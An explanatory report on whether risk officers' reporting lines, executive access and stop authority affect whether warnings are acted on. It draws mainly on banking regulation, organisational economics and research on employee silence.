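# Do reporting lines and access to executives predict whether safety warnings are acted on?

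## How a warning reaches a decision-maker, and how access is measured

Organisations that run serious risks employ people to look for dangers and warn others about them. Banks have risk officers, large companies have security chiefs, governments have scientific advisers, and the companies that build advanced AI have safety teams. Their work is much the same, so this report uses the banking term "risk function" for all of them.

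Many of these people can only warn whoever makes the decision, so regulators have taken an interest in their position in the organization. In *Corporate governance* (2026), the Basel Committee, the international body of banking supervisors, asks large banks to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO), an executive who is responsible for risk across the whole bank and reports directly to the board or its risk committee. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that build the most capable AI models, similarly allows a company to meet its duties by, among other things, giving the job of monitoring risk to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development.

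Both rules assume that a person's place in the hierarchy affects what happens to their warnings. This is hard to test because companies rarely publish their internal warnings. Outsiders can find organisation charts, salaries and losses more easily than records of conversations or the memos that might have prevented those losses. Organisations that place risk staff near the top may also differ in other ways from those that do not.

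### One warning, five steps

Suppose an analyst in a bank's risk function notices a danger in March: a third of the bank's commercial property loans depend on the same four developers, all of whom must refinance in the same year. The analyst raises it in a two-page note to the head of credit risk, who passes it up to the chief risk officer (CRO). The CRO passes it to the finance director, who takes it to the chief executive. She hears the warning, meaning that she reads the note and understands what it claims. She then acts on it by capping new lending to the four developers.

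In the last step, a warning counts as acted on only if a decision-maker changed, delayed or stopped something because of it. If the chief executive reads the note, asks good questions and concludes that the developers are sound, she has heard the warning and rejected it, which should be recorded separately. If she caps the lending because a regulator demanded it the same week, she has not acted on the warning either, although to an outsider it would look as if she had.

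Research on foreign policy draws similar distinctions. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, ask why officials notice and largely accept some warnings of war but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, describes the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse as one of many specialists who are content to be "heard and understood" and do not press for their advice to prevail. If a government listened to such an adviser but did nothing, the adviser might still consider the warning a success, while a historian might consider it a failure.

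A reporting line is the formal relation between a post and the superior who directs, assesses and can dismiss its holder. It affects some of these steps much more than others.

The reporting line does little to help an analyst notice a risk. The analyst found the four developers because she had the loan files, the time and the skill, and a different reporting line would not have given her any of these. The Basel Committee asks separately that risk staff have access to every business line that could generate material risk. The reporting line indirectly affects whether she raises the warning. Her superior writes her appraisal, and if he answers to the people who sell property loans, she has a reason not to send the note.

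Reporting lines matter most plainly when a warning is being passed up. Had the CRO reported to the chief executive, the finance director would have had no chance to shelve the note, soften it or hold it until the summer. But warnings can also travel by other routes. Meyer recalls Mukesh Kapila, the official who risked his career by warning about Darfur on BBC radio in 2004, and Captain Brett Crozier, who lost his post after copying too many people into a warning about coronavirus on the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt. An organisation chart would not have predicted how far their warnings travelled.

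A direct line can put the CRO in the room, but the chief executive still has to take the warning seriously. Meyer points out that leaders hear warnings from many quarters at once and learn to look for the interest behind each one. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* adds that a warning shifts some responsibility onto the recipient, who may therefore take it for an attempt to deflect blame. In Meyer's research, the most effective warners tended to have a good track record, understand what the decision-maker cared about, share the decision-maker's broad outlook, and accept some professional risk. They also tended to have earned personal trust through earlier contact. That trust comes from access, which suggests that a position near the top may help slowly, by building familiarity before there is anything urgent to say.

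The banking evidence is only suggestive. Mikes's *Risk Management at Crunch Time* studied fifteen large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the credit crisis, and ranked their chief risk officers (CROs) by how involved they were in strategic decisions. The eight most involved reported directly to the chief executive, had the ear of the board and its chairman, or both. But Mikes also found that a CRO's influence over the business depended on the quality and credibility of what they contributed. Four of the eight had earned that credibility by running elaborate risk models, and the other four mainly by drawing on long experience of what goes wrong in a bank. Their access could just as well be a result of their influence as its cause. Involvement in strategy also doesn't show whether any particular warning was acted on.

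As for acting, no reporting line compels it. For that the CRO would need a power of a different kind.

### Lines, contact and the power to stop

A reporting line combines the rights to direct someone's work, assess it, set their pay and dismiss them, though different people can hold these rights. The primary reporting line runs to the superior who holds most of them. The Basel Committee, for example, says the primary reporting line of the head of internal audit should run to the board or its audit committee, which should also select that person, oversee their performance and, if necessary, dismiss them. A secondary reporting line, often called a dotted line because of how charts draw it, is weaker. It gives someone the right to report to another person or body that does not direct their daily work. A chief risk officer who works for the chief executive but also reports each quarter to the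 board's risk committee has a primary line to the chief executive and a secondary line to the committee.

Access means actual contact with a decision-maker, measured by how often it happens and how many people stand in between. A security chief three levels down may have access without a direct reporting line because the chief executive trusts and telephones them, while someone with a direct line may have no access if their meetings keep getting cancelled. The Basel Committee seems to recognize this difference, since it asks for more than a direct line. It says the chief risk officer (CRO) should interact regularly with the board or its risk committee and be able to meet them with no executive directors present. The board or committee should also approve the CRO's dismissal and review the CRO's performance, pay and budget.

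Escalation means passing a warning to a higher level because the lower one has not settled it. If the head of credit risk and the head of property lending disagree about the four developers, either can take the matter to the CRO. Stop authority is the power to delay or block a decision, as distinct from the right to be heard on it. The Basel Committee describes one form, used by some banks, in which the CRO sits on the committee that approves large loans and can veto a loan but cannot vote for it. The CRO has no vote in favour because a CRO who has approved a loan will find it harder to criticise that loan later.

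In most companies, "reporting to the top" can mean reporting to the chief executive or to the board of directors. The chief executive runs the organisation from day to day, while the board supervises the chief executive and can usually replace her. The European Commission's code separates an executive function, which sets strategy and manages, from a supervisory function, which oversees and monitors the executives. According to the code, the two functions may belong to different people within a single body or to distinct parts of that body, depending on national law. In some countries the chief executive may also chair the board, in which case a reporting line that bypasses her on paper leads back to her in practice.

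A chief executive can cap lending the same day she hears a warning, but she also answers for the profits that the cap would reduce. A board has more distance from those profits but much less time. Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* found that the average board risk committee at 72 large American banking groups met 5.4 times a year. Meetings were therefore nearly ten weeks apart, so a warning held until the next one would wait about five weeks on average. The Basel Committee asks banks to raise urgent matters sooner, first with senior management and, where appropriate, with the board.

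### What researchers count

Few researchers can observe access directly, so they count things that ought to go with it.

The most literal measure of access is the number of layers between the risk officer and the chief executive. It is easy to collect, but it records the route a warning should take, which may differ from the route it does take. Layers can also change for reasons unrelated to risk. According to The Official Board's *Why top companies are slimming their C-suites*, Harvard researchers using that firm's data found that the average number of executives reporting directly to the chief executive, across the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, fell from 12.0 in 2022 to 10.9 in 2025. A risk officer who dropped a layer in those years may have been moved as part of a general cut in direct reports. A direct reporting line also doesn't guarantee much of the chief executive's attention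 when ten other people have one.

A second proxy for access is whether the chief risk officer (CRO) has executive rank. Ellul and Yerramilli used company filings from 1994 to 2009 to record whether each bank had a CRO and whether that person was an executive officer. Banks had a CRO in about 81% of bank-years, but had one with executive rank in only 40%. By 2008 the existence of the post no longer distinguished one bank from another, because all of them had a CRO, up from 40% in 1994. Executive rank may also overstate a CRO's influence. Ellul and Yerramilli raise the possibility that banks appoint risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors, while the real power stays with executives and trading desks.

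Pay is supposed to get closer to that real power. Ellul and Yerramilli divide the CRO's pay, leaving out shares and options, by the chief executive's total pay, on the theory that a company pays people roughly according to how much they matter. The average ratio was 31%. The trouble is that listed American companies had to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was among those five in just 20.5% of observations. For a CRO outside the top five, the researchers took the fifth-highest earner's ratio and subtracted one percentage point. For a bank with no CRO they used the finance chief's pay, or failing that the same fifth-place estimate. So in roughly four observations out of five the figure does not come from any CRO's actual pay. They argue that this makes a link with lower risk harder to find, since the true pay was probably lower, and that is reasonable. Still,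 most of the variation in the measure among those banks reflects what other executives earned. (The pay ratio, together with rank and the committee measures below, feeds a single index of risk management that other researchers have since taken up.)

The number of meetings can mislead as a measure of access, because people may meet more often when there is already trouble. *Board meeting frequency and firm performance* (Vafeas, 1999) examined 307 companies from 1990 to 1994 and found that those whose boards met more often were worth less. Vafeas traced this pattern to boards meeting more after the share price had fallen, and found that operating performance improved after years of unusually frequent meetings. Similarly, a CRO may see the chief executive every week because the bank is already in trouble.

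Counting meetings also treats them all as alike. Ji and colleagues (2019) used the reports of independent directors to sort the meetings of Chinese listed companies by topic. More frequent discussion of investments and acquisitions was associated with a stronger link between the chief executive's pay and the company's performance, whereas more frequent discussion of appointments tended to be associated with a weaker one. Combining the two types of meeting hides this difference. Most researchers cannot sort meetings this way because they have no record of what was said. *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion* (2022) calls board meetings a "dark room" for practitioners and academics alike. Government meetings are sometimes even harder to study, since officials may refuse to disclose even that a minister met an adviser.

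One advantage of counting board committee meetings is that companies disclose the number. Ellul and Yerramilli class a risk committee as active if it met more often than the average for that year, which puts a committee that met seven times in the same class as one that met twenty times. The count does not show whether the CRO attended or whether the executives left the room. In 69% of Ellul and Yerramilli's observations, no independent director on the risk committee had any experience in the financial industry, so a CRO with perfect access to such a committee could still have struggled to make it understand the four developers.

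### The missing denominator

The measures of access are flawed, but researchers have far less data on what happens to warnings. Ellul and Yerramilli measure bad loans, profits, share returns and tail risk, which is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in the year. Studies of security chiefs tend to count breaches. These outcomes matter, but they don't show whether anyone acted on a warning. A bank may lose little because its chief executive listened to one, because it never lent on commercial property, or because the developers it lent to were lucky.

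Case histories over-represent sound warnings that nobody heeded. If a bank's chief executive heeds a warning and caps lending to developers who later fail, the bank records a modest loss and the case attracts little attention. If she ignores it and the bank collapses, investigators find the warning in the bank's files and publish it in their report. They do not search the files of banks that survived, where they would presumably find many alarming notes that executives ignored without consequence. Meyer, drawing on cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, found that writers on the subject tend to overestimate how many warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to warn persuasively. Many of the actual warnings were vague or hedged, and a sentence that seems prescient afterwards may have been one of several caveats deep in a report.

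Even with complete records, researchers would have to choose whether to divide the number of warnings acted on by the number raised or by the number that reached leaders. Suppose staff in each of two firms raise 100 warnings in a year. The first firm has a direct line, so all 100 reach the leaders, who act on 30, and the rate is 30% by either measure. In the second, the warnings pass through layers of managers. Only 20 reach the leaders, who act on 12, which is 12% of the warnings raised but 60% of those that reached them.

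| | Warnings staff raise | Warnings that reach the top | Warnings leaders act on | As a share of those that reach the top | As a share of those staff raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct line | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| Layered | 100 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 12% |

A researcher who interviews the leaders will conclude that the layered firm is twice as responsive as the other firm, while one who interviews the staff will conclude that it is less than half as responsive. Both calculations are correct, but they use different denominators. Warnings can be lost in the layered firm without anyone acting in bad faith. If three managers in a row each pass on slightly under 60% of the warnings they receive, only about 20 of every 100 will reach the leaders. The response rate is lower still if it includes dangers that staff never reported. If staff noticed 200 dangers and reported only half, the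 leaders acted on 6% of the dangers staff knew about.

Acting on 30 warnings is not necessarily better than acting on 12, because some warnings deserve refusal. Britain drew criticism for overreacting to swine flu in 2009, which proved much milder than expected, and Meyer suggests that the memory may have been one reason officials underestimated the coronavirus eleven years later. Suppose that 15 of the 100 warnings in each firm are sound. If the managers in the layered firm are good judges, they might forward all 15 along with five weaker ones, and the leaders might act on 12, all of them sound. The leaders with the direct line, who have to read all 100 notes, might pick 30 that include only nine of the sound ones. In that case the layers help the leaders choose well. If the managers instead suppress whatever embarrasses them, perhaps three sound warnings get through, and most of the 12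 actions are wasted. The table is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone has to judge whether each warning was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

Hardly anyone collects data on whether warnings are acted on. The European Commission's code comes close. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include staff using internal reporting channels and reports being "acted upon appropriately". However, it defines "appropriate" only in general terms and sets no method for counting such reports.

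### Cautious organisations

Even without any measurement problems, a finding that firms whose risk staff have more access suffer fewer disasters would not show that access prevented any. Organisations choose how much access to give, and those that choose to give more were already different, which is a selection effect. For example, a cautious board is likely to appoint a strong CRO and see that person often. It is also likely to lend less to property developers, and would have done so without the CRO's advice. Access and safety then rise together because both come from caution.

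Ellul and Yerramilli call the banking version the business model channel. They also describe an opposing hedging channel, in which a bank that plans to take large risks builds a strong risk function to survive them. The banks with the best-placed CROs will then also have the riskiest portfolios, and access will look useless or harmful even if it helps. A raw correlation could therefore overstate or understate the benefit of access. Controlling for a bank's size or past profits removes some of the difference between cautious and bold organisations, but caution itself is not recorded in the accounts.

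The best evidence would come from an organisation that moved its risk staff up or down the hierarchy for reasons unrelated to risk, and that logged every warning before and after the move, including those its leaders rejected. A chief executive who simply wants fewer direct reports nearly meets the first condition. But she still has to choose which executives to move down, and choosing the chief risk officer reveals something about how she regards warnings.

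## The case for a direct line to the top

Supporters of a direct reporting line worry less that a chief executive will ignore a warning than that she will never hear it. In the bank with the four property developers, the analyst's note had to pass through the head of credit risk, the chief risk officer (CRO) and the finance director before it reached the chief executive. Any of them could shorten it, soften it or fail to pass it on, even without bad motives. Supporters argue that with a shorter path, more of what staff know will reach someone who can use it.

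### What gets lost between layers

The economist Oliver Williamson gave the classic account of this loss in 1967, while trying to explain why firms do not grow without limit. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts how he drew on the work of the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell a passage in a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites, yet the people in the chain often believed they had passed on everything important. Bartlett also had eighteen people each copy the previous person's drawing, and what began as an owl ended as a recognisable cat.

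Williamson argued that managers at each layer of a firm retell the information they receive, so adding layers moves the chief executive further from the basic facts. Because she is already fully occupied, she can take in news from the new parts of the firm only by giving up detail about the old ones. Williamson called the damage to information going up and instructions coming down "control loss", and he expected it even in a firm where everyone wanted the same thing.

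He measured control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If that fraction is *a* at every step, the lowest level of a firm with *n* levels carries out *a* to the power *n* − 1 of what the top executive intended. Similar arithmetic works for warnings sent upward. If each of *k* managers on the route passes on a warning with probability *p*, the share that reaches the top is *p* to the power *k*. Three managers who each pass on 70% let through 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about a third.

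| Each manager passes on | One manager | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |

The table is calculated as if each manager judges independently, but they may not. Suppose every manager passes on the same 70 routine warnings and holds back the same 30 embarrassing ones. Then 70 of every 100 warnings reach the top however many managers there are, so removing one of the three makes no difference. The other 30 would get through only by a route that bypasses all three managers.

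The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller disputed the multiplication on other grounds, arguing that good monitoring could correct errors along the way. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn replied that a copy cannot be more faithful than the original. That reply seems too hasty for warnings. If the head of credit risk checks the analyst's note and finds a fifth developer, the CRO receives a better warning than the analyst wrote.

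Managers also screen out bad warnings. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that a chain of people who must each approve a proposal rejects more good proposals than independent decision-makers would, but also lets through fewer bad ones. Suppose 15 of 100 warnings are sound, and each manager passes on 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the rest. After three managers, the chief executive receives about 13 warnings, nearly eight of them sound. She has much less to read, but she misses about half the sound warnings. If the CRO alone did the screening, she would receive 46, including 12 of the 15 sound ones. Supporters of a direct line would accept the 33 extra warnings, because reading a needless one takes a few minutes and missing a sound one might ruin the bank.

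Managers may also behave differently when they have more superiors. Sah and Stiglitz expected them to pass on more, because someone above would catch their mistakes, while organisational psychologists expected them to pass on less. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2014), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, examined about 10,000 assessments of proposals for new products and processes at a large consumer goods company, and found cases in which middle managers passed less upward where the hierarchy around them was steeper. If the same holds for warnings, an extra layer adds another manager who can stop a warning and makes the existing managers less likely to pass it on. But the comparison is loose, because a proposal for a new product rarely embarrasses anyone.

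The economist Anthony Downs argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964; published in full as *Inside Bureaucracy*, 1967) that officials distort what they tell their superiors. In a hierarchy with many levels, these distortions tend to accumulate, leaving leaders with a picture that is too optimistic and coloured by their own preconceptions. He therefore defended duplicate channels and ways of bypassing the middle of the hierarchy, which look wasteful but let leaders check how far official reports depart from the facts.

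Even an unreliable second channel can help a good deal. If the ordinary route carries 34% of warnings and a separate route independently carries 50%, then 67% arrive by at least one route. But the second route adds nothing if staff use it only for warnings that their managers have already approved.

Removing layers altogether leaves the remaining managers with more people to supervise. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn point out that a manager with five subordinates can give each more time than a manager with ten, and that removing layers could strengthen or weaken control overall. This is a reason for giving a direct line to a few posts whose warnings matter most and keeping the rest of the hierarchy as it is.

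### When the superior pays for the warning

The case for a direct line is stronger when a manager in the middle stands to lose from the warning than when he is only careless or busy. If the analyst's superior was responsible for the profits on property lending, a cap would cost him part of his bonus, and he would also decide whether the note went any further.

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a reader can learn from someone with different interests. In their model, one person knows the facts and sends a message, and another reads it and decides what to do. The sender faces no direct penalty for misleading the reader. As their interests diverge, the messages become less precise, until they carry no information and the reader rightly ignores them. *Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024) builds on this model to explain why organisations full of intelligent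 people deceive themselves.

A textbook version of the model shows how quickly this happens. Put the danger in the bank's property loans on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and suppose the chief executive wants to cut lending by that amount. The head of property lending, who alone knows the figure, wants a cut 0.1 smaller. Each is worse off in proportion to the square of the gap between the actual cut and the one they want. The chief executive can't take any precise figure from him at face value, because he would always understate it. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the danger is "serious" or "not serious", and he will choose "serious" only above 0.7. When the true danger is 0.65, she hears "not serious", assumes the average for that message, 0.35, and cuts lending by about half as much as she would if she knew the true figure. If he wants a cut 0.25 smaller,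 nothing he says is credible.

Crawford and Sobel assumed that the reader cannot check the message. The chief executive could check a two-page note with loan figures, but only if she receives it.

A superior can also distort warnings without editing them. McEntire draws on Canice Prendergast's 1993 theory of "yes men". When a superior judges staff by personal impression, a subordinate whose findings contradict the superior's beliefs risks looking incompetent, so honest people learn to report what the superior already thinks. McEntire concludes that the pressure to distort information rises when the person who receives it also evaluates the person who supplies it. An engineer who reports to an independent quality department can be franker than one whose manager writes the appraisal. McEntire's argument is a theoretical synthesis, illustrated with well-known failures such as Nokia's, where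 middle managers sent optimistic reports about a phone system they knew was failing. It has the usual weakness of case histories, because nobody looked for companies with the same incentives and honest reports.

The yes-man theory is also an argument against the simplest form of the proposal, in which the CRO stops reporting to the finance director and reports only to the chief executive. The chief executive has a conflict of interest too, because she is also responsible for profits, and she now writes the CRO's appraisal. Anyone who takes conflicts of interest seriously should therefore want the CRO to have a reporting line to the board that bypasses the chief executive, and should want the board to have a say in the CRO's pay and dismissal.

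### Reluctance to carry bad news

People hold back bad news even when they have nothing to lose by delivering it. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the "MUM effect", from keeping mum about undesirable messages. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their 1970 experiment to rule out obvious explanations, such as an existing relationship with the recipient or an expected reward or punishment. Participants given good news to pass on did so more readily than those given bad news.

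In a later experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), the messenger and the recipient never met. Researchers "lost" postcards one at a time on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more postcards with good news for the recipient than with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. This is slightly worrying for anyone who relies on volunteers to forward warnings, since warnings are important bad news.

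Neither experiment involved a boss. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews older research suggesting that hierarchy makes the reluctance worse, particularly among people who are ambitious or distrust their superior. The paper notes that this evidence is inconsistent. The researchers then interviewed 40 full-time employees about concerns they had kept to themselves. Thirty-four (85%) recalled feeling unable to raise something important with a superior at least once. The most common fear, at 30%, was being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Fear of damaging a relationship followed at 27.5%, and 22.5% feared punishment. In addition, 25% thought speaking up would be pointless, and 30% blamed the organisation's structure or culture.

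Twenty-six of the 34 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. So a problem can be widely known among colleagues without their managers knowing about it.

But the 85% is the share of interviewees who had ever kept quiet about a concern, not the share of concerns they withheld. The interviewees were also volunteers from part-time MBA classes who knew the subject of the study in advance. Many of their concerns were about pay or an incompetent colleague rather than a danger to the firm.

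Two of the same researchers, Morrison and Milliken, had already offered an explanation for employees' silence. *Sounds of Silence*, condensed from their 2000 academic article, argues that senior managers fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates, because it seems less accurate and more threatening coming from them. Managers therefore ask for little of it and show annoyance when they get it, and staff compare notes and conclude that it is wise to stay silent. Many levels of hierarchy reinforce the pattern, because leaders rarely meet junior employees and so do not learn to trust them. The article does not test this theory. If it is right, a direct line imposed on unwilling leaders will bring them fewer warnings than its designers hope.

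For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010), Detert and Treviño interviewed 89 employees in four units of a high-tech multinational. They chose units that had scored very differently on a company survey about speaking up. When the employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss.

The reasons differed by level, however. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, people mentioned futility about 1.8 times as often as fear when discussing their immediate boss, mostly because they thought the boss lacked the power to act. Fear mattered more with higher leaders, and much of it was general deference to rank rather than a response to a particular incident. Formal channels such as hotlines and open-door policies could even make people feel less safe by reminding them that speaking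 up was dangerous, and one employee seemed to doubt the ombudsman's independence, asking who paid the ombudsman's salary.

The first half of that finding favours direct access, because if people keep quiet because their boss cannot do anything, they need to reach someone who can. Reitzig and Maciejovsky's laboratory study is consistent with this. Its subjects became much less willing to pass ideas up when they felt they had no control over the outcome, while fear of criticism for mistakes had little effect. INFORMS's *Speaking Up and Getting Results* (2023) also describes a study of employees' ideas in which speaking to managers with the authority to act was associated with a 12–15% increase in ideas implemented and later sales performance, while speaking to peers was associated with a 10% decrease.

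The second half is harder to answer, since it implies that the person best able to act is also the most frightening to approach. The best reply is that a CRO, unlike an ordinary employee, is hired to bring bad news. A standing monthly meeting with risk on the agenda also makes raising problems routine, because the CRO doesn't have to decide each time whether one is serious enough to take to the top.

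Rank may help as well. MacMillan, Hurst and colleagues (2019), in *Who says there's a problem*, studied 55 leaders and 214 of their employees and found that higher-ranking employees were more likely to give priority to messages about threats. Leaders showed more interest in such messages when they came from high-ranking people they were not close to. Unexpectedly, employees who were on good terms with the leader sent fewer warnings. This seems at odds with Meyer's finding that trust earned through earlier contact makes a warning more persuasive. Perhaps friendship makes a warning easier to believe but more uncomfortable to give. If so, a CRO should see the chief executive often but avoid becoming a close friend.

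### How banking regulators adopted the argument

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wrote much of this reasoning into rules and guidance. The British government asked Sir David Walker, a former banker and central bank official, to examine how banks were governed. His Walker Review of November 2009 recommended that a bank's chief risk officer (CRO) have "total independence from individual business units". Under its recommendations, the CRO could still report to the chief executive or finance director but would also report to the board's risk committee, with "direct access to the chairman of the committee in the event of need". The bank would need the board's prior agreement to remove the CRO.

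Walker thus left the conflicted superior in place but gave the CRO a way to bypass him, much as Downs had suggested for government departments. The finance director in the example could still have the CRO report to him, but he could no longer be sure that nobody else heard from the CRO.

The Basel Committee took a similar view in its 2015 principles. It accepted that formal reporting lines vary between banks, but wanted the CRO to have access to the board or its risk committee "without impediment". It also asked banks to disclose publicly when a CRO was removed and to discuss the reasons with their supervisor, which makes it harder to dismiss someone quietly for an unwelcome warning. The direct line to the board in the Committee's 2026 text follows the same reasoning.

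American regulators went further and required two reporting lines. In 2014 the Federal Reserve issued a rule under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress had passed in 2010 in response to the crisis. The rule required CROs of bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to report "directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". It also required that their pay be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks. The two lines complement each other because the chief executive can act faster and the committee is more detached.

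These rules mostly concern the top of the hierarchy. They cover far less of the chain between an analyst and the CRO, where a warning may be lost before the CRO sees it.

### What the case predicts

If information is lost between layers, removing a layer should raise the share of sound warnings acted on. Suppose the bank removes the finance director from the route but keeps the head of credit risk and the CRO. If each passes on 70% of the sound warnings they receive, 49 of every 100 will reach the chief executive, up from 34. If she acts on the same proportion as before, she will act on 43% more sound warnings. The prediction fails if she gives each warning less attention because she receives more. The gain would show only in a rate based on all the warnings staff raised.

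A reporting line that bypasses a superior with a conflict of interest should also raise the share of warnings that are acted on, mainly among those that threaten the superior's interests. If the chief risk officer can reach the board without going through the finance director, the share should rise more for warnings about business that earns the finance director his bonus than for warnings about a flooded data centre. If both rose equally, that would suggest another cause, such as a more cautious new board.

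Finally, more frequent contact should help even when reporting lines stay the same. If a CRO meets the chief executive monthly instead of quarterly, the CRO should raise problems earlier, and the chief executive should act on more of the sound warnings. The fairest test would use meetings scheduled well in advance, since people also meet more often when a bank is in trouble.

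## The case that power and incentives matter more than access

Suppose the bank gives its CRO everything supporters of a direct line ask for. The note about the four property developers reaches the chief executive in two days, unchanged. She reads it, agrees the figures are right, and keeps lending because property earned a quarter of last year's profit.

Critics of the case for access make two different arguments. Some hold that influence comes from information, incentives and credibility, so a post's place on the organisation chart is weak evidence of it. If they are right, moving the chief risk officer (CRO) up the hierarchy will change little. Others think closeness to power matters a good deal, but that an adviser who wants to be invited back may tone the message down. In that case, moving the CRO up could do harm.

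### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. People with formal authority often lack real authority. For example, shareholders have limited control over their boards, and top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose among several projects whose value neither knows at first. Each can put effort into finding out. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she learns nothing, she accepts his recommendation, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and his favourite will probably do her some good. He then has real authority, although she still has the formal right to decide.

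If the superior learns the facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority in (1 − *E*) × *e* of decisions. If a chief risk officer (CRO) learns the facts 80% of the time, a busy chief executive who learns them only 20% of the time will follow the CRO in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. At a bank with the same reporting line, a chief executive who made her career in property lending might learn the facts 70% of the time, and would then follow the CRO in only 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of cases.

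The superior investigates harder when she has more at stake and when she trusts the subordinate's aims less. Her gain from learning the facts is proportional to 1 − *αe*, where *α* is the share of her best possible profit that she expects from his favourite project. With *e* at 80%, the gain is 0.28 of that profit when *α* is 0.9 and 0.76 when *α* is 0.3. She therefore gains nearly three times as much from investigating when their interests conflict, and once informed she may overrule him. The CRO will therefore be overruled on the bank's most profitable business, even if smaller disagreements go the CRO's way.

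The model fits some warnings badly. In it, an uninformed superior prefers the subordinate's favourite project to doing nothing, which is a reasonable assumption when the subordinate proposes a loan. But acting on a warning means giving up profits she can already see, and a chief executive who doesn't understand the warning may carry on as before. The head of property lending may then have the real authority over property loans.

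A lender also has a reason to keep quiet. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's will withhold what he knows, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. A direct line to the chief executive lets the chief risk officer report what the risk function has found, but it doesn't make lenders share their files with the risk function.

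### When a veto fails

Giving the CRO stop authority, rather than only a hearing, may not be enough. *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) presents a model in which independent risk management can fail even when the risk manager has that authority.

A trader chooses between two assets with the same expected value, one riskier than the other. A public signal suggests which of them will pay off. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so she leans towards the riskier asset even when the signal points to the safer one. The risk manager approves the purchase only if his expected reward exceeds the cost of the capital it would tie up. He is more likely to approve an asset that fits the signal, which gives the trader a reason to propose one that does.

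To see how much this helps, suppose the risk manager's reward is the same whichever asset succeeds, and the cost of capital is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range. The trader will then follow a signal in favour of the safer asset as long as the bonus on the riskier one is not too large. The table gives the largest such bonus as a multiple of the bonus on the safer asset.

| The signal is right | Nobody checks the trader | An independent risk manager checks |
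|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 60% | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 70% | 2.3 times | 5.4 times |

With a signal that is right 60% of the time, the risk manager keeps the trader honest as long as the bonus for the riskier asset is less than 2.25 times the bonus for the safer one. If it is three times as large, the trader proposes the riskier asset every time. The veto still blocks some of those purchases, but it no longer changes what the trader proposes. If the risk manager's own reward is 1.5 times as large when the riskier asset succeeds, the limit falls from 2.25 to 1.5, the same as if nobody checked the trader.

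Traders can also win over risk managers, for example with the prospect of a lucrative job on the trading floor. Landier and colleagues mention Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised bets cost the French bank Société Générale about €5 billion. The bank's internal inquiry reported collusion by a member of the middle office, the staff who process and check trades. In the model, such deals become more likely as the gap widens between what the trader and the risk manager stand to gain. Flat pay for risk staff removes their stake in the traders' bets, but it also widens this gap and so makes them easier to win over.

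They propose that the bank charge more for the capital behind investments that the evidence counts against. In its own account of its losses on American mortgages, the Swiss bank UBS said it had passed its cheap funding on to its businesses without any such adjustment. The model shows that traders' pay can defeat a power much stronger than a direct reporting line, but it does not include reporting lines, so it cannot show that they are useless.

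### How risk managers gained influence

Field research inside banks also finds that people with similar positions can have very different influence. In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013) compared the risk groups at two British banks, which they call Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had the same influence on paper, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialism.

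*How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) draws on five years of fieldwork at two British banks. Earlier researchers had mostly explained experts' influence by their place in the organisation's structure or their personal connections. Hall and colleagues stress "toolmaking", the way risk managers adopt, use and rework tools for communicating with other managers. At Saxon, one of the banks, risk managers kept control of the design of the quarterly risk report but included business managers' ideas and made sure that non-specialists could follow the results. CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* describes a British risk manager who rose from routine checking to a position of influence over about a decade, helped by a booklet on risk, of which she distributed 10,000 copies.

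A tool like this can deliver a warning without anyone having to decide to raise it. If the bank's quarterly report always lists its ten largest concentrations of lending, the four developers will appear in it even if the analyst is afraid to mention them.

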